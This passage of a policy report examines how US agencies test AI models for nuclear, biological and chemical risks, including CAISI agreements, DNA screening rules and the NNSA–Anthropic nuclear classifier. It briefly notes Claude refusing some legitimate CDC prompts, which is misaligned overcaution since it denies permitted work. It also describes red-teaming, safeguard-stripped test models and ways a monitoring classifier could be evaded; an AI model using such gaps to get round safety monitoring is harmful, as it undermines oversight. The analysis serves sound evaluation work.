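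Staff may be as scarce as money. One of DOE's stated priorities for 2027, repeated word for word from a year earlier, is to "develop and retain" experts who can apply their knowledge of nuclear science to AI to make "timely evaluations" of frontier models. In April 2026, NNSA's administrator told a House subcommittee that the agency faced intense competition from private employers and that 16.6% of its federal staff would be eligible to retire by the end of the fiscal year (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). His remarks covered the whole agency, but people who understand both warheads and language models must be among the easiest to lose to AI companies.

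Williams also said the office conducts "rigorous, objective technical assessments" of several subjects, including "applications of AI", to inform planning by the Department of War and other agencies. "Applications of AI" could cover far more than chatbots. The main readers of these assessments seem to be military planners. Williams did not mention AI developers, who would need to know the findings to change a model.

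### TRAINS

On 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed Memorandum 25, the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced a taskforce to bring the government's testers together. The institute chairs the taskforce, which is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its list of subjects begins with radiological and nuclear security, followed by chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

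The Department of Energy (DOE) brought ten national laboratories into the taskforce. Its version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), names them as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The number of laboratories is a poor guide to how many people test models for nuclear risks. Lawrence Berkeley received about $0.3 million from NNSA's counterterrorism office for 2026, a tiny fraction of Livermore's share, and may well have joined for one of the taskforce's other subjects. Pacific Northwest chose two representatives whose jobs are about AI rather than weapons. PNNL (2024) reported that December that they were the head of its investment in generative AI and a research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy.

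TRAINS members agreed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. However, TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks it uses, and it does not seem to have published any risk assessments or red-teaming results under its own name.

Some evidence suggests that the taskforce is active. When CAISI announced new agreements with developers in May 2026, NIST (2026) said that evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. An NNSA scientist could therefore use classified knowledge in a CAISI test of a commercial model, though NIST gave no example of this.

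Memorandum 25 had kept nuclear risk out of the institute's own testing, so the TRAINS taskforce could coordinate nuclear tests only if DOE was willing to run them. NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum. Trump removed that basis for the taskforce in June 2026, a month after NIST last updated its announcement. The taskforce may have continued, since agencies don't need a presidential order to keep meeting.

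The lack of published results from CAISI may also have become less informative. In June, Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. The letter is evidence that such reports existed but does not confirm them. If they were right, outsiders can infer almost nothing about how much testing took place from the absence of published CAISI or TRAINS results after that month. The reports concerned CAISI, however, and cannot explain why NNSA had published so little before then.

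### The budget

NNSA has no separate budget line for testing AI models. The work is funded under Nuclear Threat Science, which is part of the counterterrorism office's budget. That office receives most of the money Congress gives to the Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response programme. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars by US fiscal year, which starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The figures for 2024 and the 2026 request come from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, and the others come from the equivalent document for 2027.

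| | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response | 503.0 | 530.9 | 630.0 | 531.5 | 685.6 |
| Part for the Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation | 483.9 | 507.1 | 596.9 | 498.3 | 650.6 |
| Part of that for Nuclear Threat Science | 147.7 | 148.0 | 190.5 | 148.0 | 200.1 |

Biden signed Memorandum 25 in the fourth week of fiscal year 2025. DOE's Nuclear Threat Science subprogramme received about $0.3 million more that year than the year before. For 2026, DOE requested a further $42.6 million for it, partly to strengthen its assessments of nuclear threats, but Congress funded none of the increase. Between 2025 and 2026, emergency management gained $9.3 million and the counterterrorism office lost $8.7 million, leaving the programme's total nearly flat.

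So the memorandum brought no visible new money to the part of NNSA that had to carry it out. NNSA must have drawn largely on money and people from other work, or on funds outside this budget, for whatever it built to test models while the memorandum was in force. An agency can support a modest effort that way, but it is harder to imagine it supporting the standing capability the memorandum described, which would test every important model quickly.

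DOE's account of the programme does not specify how much of Nuclear Threat Science's funding goes to AI. The subprogramme also runs experiments on nuclear materials, models how improvised devices behave and assesses the risks of new reactors. In explaining the increase it wants for 2027, DOE lists AI under "nuclear security assessments", together with faster reviews of civil nuclear technology. The $148.0 million for 2026 is therefore the most the subprogramme could spend on AI that year, and the real amount is probably a small part of it.

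Nearly half of the $685.6 million would go to the emergency support team, and much of the rest to forensics, training and buildings, so the total does not measure spending on AI risk. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts NNSA's full request for 2027 at $32.8 billion, most of it for the US stockpile. The $685.6 million is about 2% of that request.

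The 2027 figures were also still requests at the start of December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, because Congress had not passed the spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee proposed 13% less than DOE requested for the nonproliferation account, which includes counterterrorism, and the Senate committee's majority proposed 8% more in a draft. Counterterrorism makes up less than a third of that account, so neither total shows what Nuclear Threat Science would get. Given what happened in 2026, it would be unwise to count on the increase.

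The same account also funds mitigations unrelated to AI models. NNSA secures radioactive sources and replaces hospital machines that contain caesium-137, which someone could use in a dirty bomb. Williams told the subcommittee that by April 2026 NNSA had removed or contracted to remove 94% of the country's caesium blood irradiators. Congress gave the radiological security programme $258.0 million for 2026, far more than Nuclear Threat Science received in total.

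For 2027, DOE requested $64.9 million less for radiological security and $52.1 million more for Nuclear Threat Science. DOE did not present this as a trade, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the lower requests for material security to leftover money from 2026. But if access to material is a terrorist's main obstacle, as the workshop experts thought, the harm from a lasting cut to radiological security could easily exceed the benefit of better model testing.

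### The technology award

One sum does name AI testing as a purpose. The Technology Modernization Fund, a central federal fund for updating agencies' computer systems, has committed $28.372 million to NNSA for a project that began in December 2025. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* divides the project into three parts:

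- FireGuard, which maps wildfires that could threaten nuclear sites, among other places;
- Turbo FRMAC, a program that emergency teams use to assess radiological accidents and attacks;
- computing infrastructure with which NNSA can build, deploy and test AI models for nuclear security.

By April 2026, NNSA had obligated (legally committed to spend) $7,788,750, or 27% of the award. The fund does not publish how the award is split, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for AI. An even split would give the AI part about $9.5 million, but updating an old emergency program and automating fire maps could easily cost more or less than that. NNSA had therefore committed at most $7.8 million of this money to AI infrastructure by that date.

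In explaining why NNSA needed the money, the fund lists limited AI infrastructure among the agency's "critical vulnerabilities" and says this "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". So NNSA apparently still lacked the means to test models quickly some ten months after the date that Memorandum 25 had set for a rapid testing capability.

This may mean less than it appears to. An agency applying for money has a strong incentive to describe its equipment as inadequate. NNSA may also have been able to test models slowly, by having a few experts type questions into a chatbot on a classified computer. And the AI part of the project covers both companies' frontier models and models that NNSA wants to build itself to detect or reduce nuclear security threats. Some of the money, perhaps most of it, may go to NNSA's own models.

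Even so, this is the most specific official admission of a shortfall, and it is consistent with the flat budget. Speed matters because developers now release important models every few months, so a team that needs half a year to test one will often report on a model that people have stopped using.

### Traces of the evaluations and reports

Memorandum 25 called for DOE to produce a testing capability, a first evaluation and a yearly assessment for the president, all due in 2025. The evidence for each is quite different.

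The Department of Energy probably had part of the testing capability by mid-2025, when it wrote its budget justification for 2026. It asked for money to "maintain" a "repeatable" framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability, and agencies do not usually ask to maintain something they have not yet built. But the framework could be little more than an agreed method and a set of questions. The technology award suggests that the computers to run it quickly came later, if they have arrived at all.

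On 7 May 2025, fifteen days after the evaluation deadline, NNSA's acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, testified before a House subcommittee. In *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*, Robbins (2025) listed among the agency's accomplishments of the past year that it was "using innovative red-teaming techniques" to reduce the risk of someone developing a weapon of mass destruction with AI. She did not name a model, give a result or mention the deadline.

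Her statement matches Anthropic's account of a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff, which later led to a jointly built classifier. The agency and the company have different reasons to discuss this work, yet they describe the same kind of activity over the same period, so NNSA very likely evaluated at least one frontier model by April 2025. No public source shows whether officials counted this work as the evaluation that the memorandum ordered.

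There is no public record of the yearly assessment. Williams did not mention it when he testified in April 2026, nine months after the first one was due. In its budget justification for 2027, DOE promises evaluations but names no model that NNSA has tested and does not refer to an assessment for the president. The record is about equally consistent with DOE having delivered a classified report on time, delivered one late or never written one.

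Congress could have asked NNSA about its evaluations of AI models, but members seem to have had other priorities. The Congressional Research Service lists the main subjects of five hearings on NNSA's 2027 budget. They include the production of plutonium cores for warheads, Iran, and explosive nuclear testing, but not the testing of AI models. The service also lists instructions to NNSA, and the only AI briefing among them concerns the agency's use of AI to design and maintain US warheads. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested audits from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, but those audits do not cover the evaluations either. These lists cover only selected activity, so a member may have asked about the evaluations in a hearing or behind closed doors.

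A House bill of 27 July 2026 would direct NNSA to establish a nuclear evaluation programme for advanced AI (AIP, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, 2026).

NNSA has good reason to keep test results secret, but much less reason to conceal that a test took place. It already publishes similar figures for other sensitive work. Robbins and Williams testified that its emergency support team carried out 27 unclassified response operations in 2024 and 80 in 2025. A list of the models NNSA has tested might show an adversary which ones nobody had checked. The number of models tested, or the date the president received the assessment, would not reveal which models were unchecked or anything about weapons.

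## Agency records on biological and chemical risks

Several US agencies share the work on biological and chemical risks from AI, and more of it is public than the nuclear testing of AI models, which DOE handles mostly in secret. The Department of Homeland Security studied the threat, CAISI tests models, and NIST is taking on the job of checking the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. This division of work makes it harder than in the nuclear case to say who is responsible for the outcome.

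### The Homeland Security report of 2024

Homeland Security's report on AI and CBRN threats was due on 27 April 2024 under Biden's 2023 executive order. According to MeriTalk, the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page document in late April with help from DOE, AI companies, academics and independent testers. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the White House received it that month, so the department met its deadline or came very close. The department published the report on 21 June.

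The DHS report is mainly about chemical and biological agents, although its title refers to CBRN weapons, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the fullest account of the findings. The office worried that AI companies took varied approaches to safety and had "inconsistent access" to people who understand chemical and biological threats. It also noted that much basic science can be used for good or harm, and that the United States had no overarching law on AI research. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

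Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports that access to a laboratory remained an obstacle for attackers. But the DHS office warned that cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. If so, someone with advice from an AI model but no practical skill could pay a lab to do some of the skilled work.

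The office made a long list of recommendations. The most relevant to AI models were:

- a standard framework under which outside experts test models before release, with reporting of any hazards that turn up later;
- standard questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- criteria for keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to how a pathogen causes disease, out of public databases on which AI could train;
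- customer checks for high-risk tools and services;
- common guidance for agencies on which information about AI and CBRN weapons to classify;
- training on CBRN threats for red-teamers who pass a background check or hold a security clearance.

The Department of Homeland Security also recommended that developers protect model weights from theft and restrict access to specialized tools, such as those that design biological molecules. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, presented the recommendations as longer-term objectives that might guide later policy, and no agency or company was required to adopt them.

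Several later measures resemble the report's recommendations. The government signed its first testing agreements with developers two months after the report came out. Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, assigned tasks on measuring dangerous capabilities, publishing biological data and protecting sensitive information. The federal policy of November 2026 on synthetic DNA includes customer checks. Officials may well have got some of these ideas from the report, but most were already circulating, and the 2023 order had called for DNA screening. Trump later rescinded Memorandum 25, so any uptake through it did not last. The fate of some other proposals, including a "safe harbor" for people who report hazards, is unclear.

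### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI leads the unclassified testing. On 29 August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the institute to get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

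On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research.

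Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then estimate how much harm would follow if someone got around the safeguards or stole the weights.

CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or fix a problem. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to make them. The Congressional Research Service observed in July 2026 that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out some frontier developers. The three additions reduced the number of developers left out.

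The May 2026 announcement refers to national security risks without naming any type of weapon. CAISI's mission statement names biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST still omits nuclear risk from the statement, even though Memorandum 25, which established that exclusion, is no longer in effect.

### CAISI's resources and published tests

CAISI's resources are harder to trace than NNSA's. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post rather than a budget record, puts NIST's AI work at $55 million. NIST also does AI research outside CAISI, so this figure doesn't show CAISI's budget or how much of it goes to biology and chemistry. The post counts 17 tasks for CAISI under the AI Action Plan and groups testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers in one of them.

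Several areas of work compete for staff time at CAISI. Official slides from March 2026 list five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting US AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Biological testing could come under secure deployment, but the list gives no sign that it is a priority. The slides name a chief of staff but give no headcount.

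By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has not disclosed how many covered biology or chemistry. Two early evaluations, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, included biological capabilities. The institute and its British counterpart conducted both in late 2024, before the models were released, and published the results. If officials counted these as the two tests that Memorandum 25 required by April 2025, the institute met the requirement months early.

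Later publications contain less about biological risk. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes assessments of several Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and another joint exercise with the British institute. The list's short descriptions do not mention biology or chemistry, though the full assessments might. CAISI can download open-weight models like these Chinese ones without any agreement, and it has no partner company to offend by publishing its findings.

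GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, two months after a senator asked about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing test results. Any such instruction evidently did not cover everything, and it may have applied only to American models. In that case, the public would have less information about the models Americans use most than about foreign ones.

In October 2024 CAISI also asked researchers and companies how to develop and use "chem-bio" models responsibly. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defines these as models that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. CAISI said the answers might inform its approach to biosecurity evaluations and mitigations.

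Its newest product is a draft guide to measuring uplift, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Good guidance would help, because a model can score well on biology questions without making a novice any more capable in a laboratory. The draft covers how to run a test, but not what a developer should do about a bad result.

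The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes that CAISI first rank biological risks by how bad the outcome would be, then identify the model capabilities that could lead to the worst outcomes, and only then write evaluations for them. The centre thinks companies already spend heavily on large batteries of tests, which can draw attention towards less serious risks. The advice seems right for a small agency, because a CAISI test that repeats a developer's test adds an independent check but little new knowledge.

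### The classified roadmap and pilot

Even in biology, some testing requires classified information. Testers can use intelligence about what hostile groups have tried, and where they failed, to decide which questions matter most. Memorandum 25 therefore called for a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests by May 2025 and a DOE pilot project by July.

It is unclear whether the agencies produced the roadmap or ran the pilot. NIST mentions neither in its descriptions of CAISI's mission, its 2026 agreements or the TRAINS taskforce. This is weak evidence that they were not carried out, since DOE was supposed to run the pilot and an agency may reasonably not disclose classified work.

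Officials could probably put a commercial model through a classified biology test now, because most of the necessary arrangements seem to exist. TRAINS covers chemical and biological security and, according to NIST, includes the agencies that had to write the roadmap. CAISI's 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. It is unknown whether anyone has run such a test, and since June 2026 no public order has required one.

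### The end of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office

Homeland Security was supposed to help with those classified tests, but it has since lost the office that wrote its 2024 report.

The government created the office in 2018 by merging two existing ones. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Its legal authorization came up for renewal in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal in Congress. That left the office an easy target for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

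Congress broke up the office through Homeland Security's spending bill for 2026. Patrick Coyle, who writes the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported that the office's training group moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which already does much of the department's training, and that its radiation detectors went to the border agency. He thinks both transfers make sense, but expects the department's work in this area to lose influence because a civil service coordinator now does the job of an assistant secretary.

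On 23 June 2026, a month after the blog post, the White House budget office approved a schedule for funds that still carried the old office's name (OMB, 2026). This shows that money for some of the office's functions continued, but not that the office itself survived, because account names often stay in use after an office closes.

Neither source says where the staff who worked on AI went. A small group that understands both pathogens and language models is harder to transfer intact than a radiation detector, because its members may be sent to different agencies. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts, out of fear that AI could enable biological attacks.

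### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The most concrete result of that renewed interest concerns the supply of synthetic DNA and has little to do with testing models. Biologists often order synthetic DNA from companies, though some laboratories now print their own with benchtop synthesizers. A model might help someone decide what DNA to order, but that person would still need a company or a synthesizer to make it.

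Federal guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids began in 2010 as a voluntary best practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the industry later based its own standards on the guidance and updated them in 2017, and the government revised the guidance in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI then called for firmer measures. On 29 April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

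To receive federal life-sciences funding, laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) for "sequences of concern", meaning sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. They could choose their own screening software, applying NIST standards where they existed, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The framework also provided for changes to the 200-nucleotide rule from 13 October 2026.

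On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, posted a notice about the revision on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and promised an update once a new version was available. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter, which the biotechnology magazine GEN reported in *Open Letter* (2026).

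The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out how it will work. When a federally funded laboratory wants synthetic DNA:

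1. The laboratory must order from a certified "Adherent Supplier".
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
3. The supplier runs every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening system that NIST has verified, which looks for sequences of concern.
4. If the system flags the order, it reports this directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
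5. The supplier keeps records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. NIST will also write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team both screening systems and suppliers, who until now have largely vouched for their own compliance.

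A laboratory that violates the rules can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people who take federal research money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers that serve both groups may screen everyone because it is easier than running two systems, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. The people most likely to misuse synthetic DNA presumably don't have federal grants, so much of the policy's effect on them depends on how many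 suppliers screen every customer.

The experts 王 cites raised other doubts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a determined person could get around the minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use (it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or replace them), and that people can modify an organism without ordering synthetic DNA.

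Gronvall was also concerned that the policy applies only in the United States. Before the policy came out, Hopkins (2026) was more hopeful, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. Both could be right if large exporters comply with the policy and small local suppliers ignore it.

AI also makes screening harder, because software that looks for known dangerous sequences could miss a new one that an AI tool has designed to do the same thing. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. This testing would connect the two halves of the biological work, because someone who knows what current models can design would have to help set the tests.

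At the start of December 2026 the policy was a month old. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the full rules will apply from October 2027. NIST first has to write standards and verify screening systems, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy was not sure the money would arrive, given how much NIST has to do in a short time. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, as Trump's did with the 2024 framework. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could put screening into law. NTI hopes Congress will merge them into one bill that covers every supplier.

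### The biological and nuclear records side by side

The five questions about implementation give different answers for the two kinds of risk.

| | Nuclear and radiological | Biological and chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone assign the task? | Yes, to DOE, until June 2026 | Unclassified tests: yes, to CAISI, now by recommendation and its mission statement. Classified tests: no lead agency. DNA screening: yes, under the 2026 policy |
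| Did anyone fund it? | No visible increase in the main budget; an unknown share of a $28.4 million technology award | No known figure for CAISI's biological tests; money for NIST's screening duties uncertain |
| Did the agency perform it? | Very likely, for at least one model | Yes for the 2024 threat report and some unclassified tests; unknown for classified tests; screening not yet fully in effect |
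| Did the agency report the result? | No public results | The threat report and a few tests are public; most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are not |
| Did anyone act on it? | Yes, in NNSA's joint work with Anthropic | Yes, in DNA screening, though not in response to any known model test |

Public reporting is clearly better on biological risks than on nuclear ones. Outsiders can read what Homeland Security recommended and what CAISI's predecessor found in two models, and they can check whether the new DNA policy is meeting its deadlines. NNSA has published nothing comparable.

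CAISI has a weaker public record than NNSA of turning test results into safeguards. NNSA's tests of Anthropic's models contributed to a safeguard that the agency and the company built together. CAISI probably does something similar when it passes its findings to companies, but it has not named a biological or chemical weakness that a developer fixed as a result. The government's main biological mitigation took its present form through a separate order on laboratory safety, and the case for it depends little on CAISI's tests.

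## Joint tests by developers and the US nuclear agency

NNSA and Anthropic jointly built a classifier to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. This is the best-documented case of a US agency's model tests leading a company to change its product's safeguards, though most of the documentation comes from Anthropic.

### Red-teaming on classified computers

The tests began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, and the public learned of them that November. Axios reported that the pilot was due to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model in June 2024, so NNSA was still working on it months after the public got access.

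The classified setting protected both the questions and the answers. An answer might contain Restricted Data, which a company cannot keep on ordinary servers. The questions can be secret too, because what a weapon scientist asks about can reveal which details matter. NNSA's experts therefore could not safely have put their best questions to the public version of Claude.

The tests seem to have continued past February, since Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on the evaluations. The company gave no results and did not disclose whether the testers had a version of Claude without its usual refusals, or whether any answer had worried them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the classifier was a response to something NNSA found or a precaution against later models.

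### How the two sides built the classifier

The classifier became public on 21 August 2025, when Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compared it to a spam filter. Each side had something it could not share. NNSA had to keep its secrets from the company, and Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations from the government. By Anthropic's account, they worked around this as follows:

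1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that experience, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
4. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless.
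5. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
6. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.
7. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a portion of real Claude traffic.

There were more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. A company spokesperson told the outlet that, to protect privacy, Anthropic generated the prompts instead of using real conversations.

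This procedure avoids the main difficulty in testing AI models for nuclear risks, which is that officials reveal a secret when they confirm a correct answer. NNSA never had to tell Anthropic whether Claude's answers were correct. It only had to judge whether a conversation was worrying, which it could be even if every answer was wrong.

Some information still passes to the company. Anyone with the list, or with enough of NNSA's labels, would know roughly which topics concern the agency. That is a good reason not to publish the list, but it is very unlikely to be classified, since Anthropic runs a tool built from it on ordinary commercial traffic.

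Keeping the list shareable may have weakened the classifier. If some of the most dangerous subjects are secret, NNSA would have had to describe them vaguely or leave them out. The classifier could then be least reliable on those subjects, and a test built from the same shareable material would not reveal the weakness.

### The published accuracy

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of all items correctly.

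Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless items, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. All the errors were misses, so the overall error rate (3.8%) must equal the miss rate (5.2%) multiplied by the harmful share of the test. That share is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73%, so about 27% of the items were harmless. If the percentages come from the set of just over 300 prompts, they fit a test of about 315 items, with 230 harmful items, 12 of which the classifier missed, and 85 harmless ones. Other totals also fit, but the counts would be similar unless the test was much larger than 300.

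Anthropic reported no false alarms on 85 harmless conversations, but that is a small sample. If the classifier flags a fraction *p* of harmless conversations, the chance that it flags none of *n* such conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. For 85 conversations, this puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about 3.5%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 100 would have had about a 43% chance of flagging none of the 85.

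The detection rate is also uncertain, though less so because harmful items were more numerous. Twelve misses in 230 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 9%.

Both calculations assume that the test resembled real use, but the test was probably easier. Anthropic describes the artificial data as "clear examples" of harmful and harmless exchanges. Anthropic also refined the classifier repeatedly. If it did so after seeing mistakes on certain prompts and then measured the classifier on the same prompts, the final score would be too high. The company may well have kept a fresh set of prompts for the last measurement, but its account doesn't mention one.

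### Rare harms and false alarms

When real cases are rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Imagine that users have 10 million conversations with a model and that 10 of them are real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. (These numbers are invented. Anthropic publishes neither figure.) A filter that catches 95% of harmful conversations will find 9 or 10 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer opening flagged conversations at random would have to read about 1,050, on average, for each real one.

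The table uses different false-alarm rates and keeps the other assumptions the same. The last column shows how many harmless conversations a test would need to rule out a higher rate, by the rule of three, if all of them were labelled correctly.

| False-alarm rate across all traffic | False alarms in 10 million conversations | Flagged conversations per real case | Harmless test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
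| 1% | 100,000 | 10,500 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,050 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 106 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 12 | 300,000 |

A test with 85 harmless items is too small for even the first row. The filter may perform better on real traffic than on this test, because the harmless items were presumably about nuclear subjects, which are harder to classify than the code, recipes and homework most people ask Claude about. If only one conversation in 1,000 touches on anything nuclear, and the classifier wrongly flags 3.5% of those and nothing else, it would raise 350 false alarms in 10 million conversations. Data from real traffic could show whether the actual number is closer to 350 or many thousands, but the published test cannot.

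Anthropic has released a little information of that kind, but no numbers. Its blog post describes the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage" of Claude traffic. The company's shorter announcement, *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, says that the classifier is running on Claude traffic but doesn't mention that it is experimental or that it monitors only a percentage. If that percentage was small, the classifier would not have examined most harmful conversations, whatever its detection rate.

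On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic then used a step it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and this correctly classified them as harmless. In the invented example, if a second step like this removed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases, it would leave about 100 false alarms and 9 real cases, which one person could read in a few days. However, the second step could also dismiss a real attempt disguised as discussion of the news.

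Anthropic gives one example of a real detection. The classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But the red-teamers were trying to be alarming, and someone who wanted to avoid attention would phrase things differently.

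Planning a weapon would take many conversations, so a classifier that misses 5% of individual conversations should rarely miss all of them. The chance of missing five in a row would be less than one in a million if the misses were independent, but they are unlikely to be, since a person who finds a wording the classifier doesn't recognize will probably keep using it.

False alarms also hinder legitimate experts when a safeguard blocks answers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly in court, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The nuclear classifier seems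 to carry less of this risk because Anthropic describes it as a monitoring tool and does not mention blocking answers.

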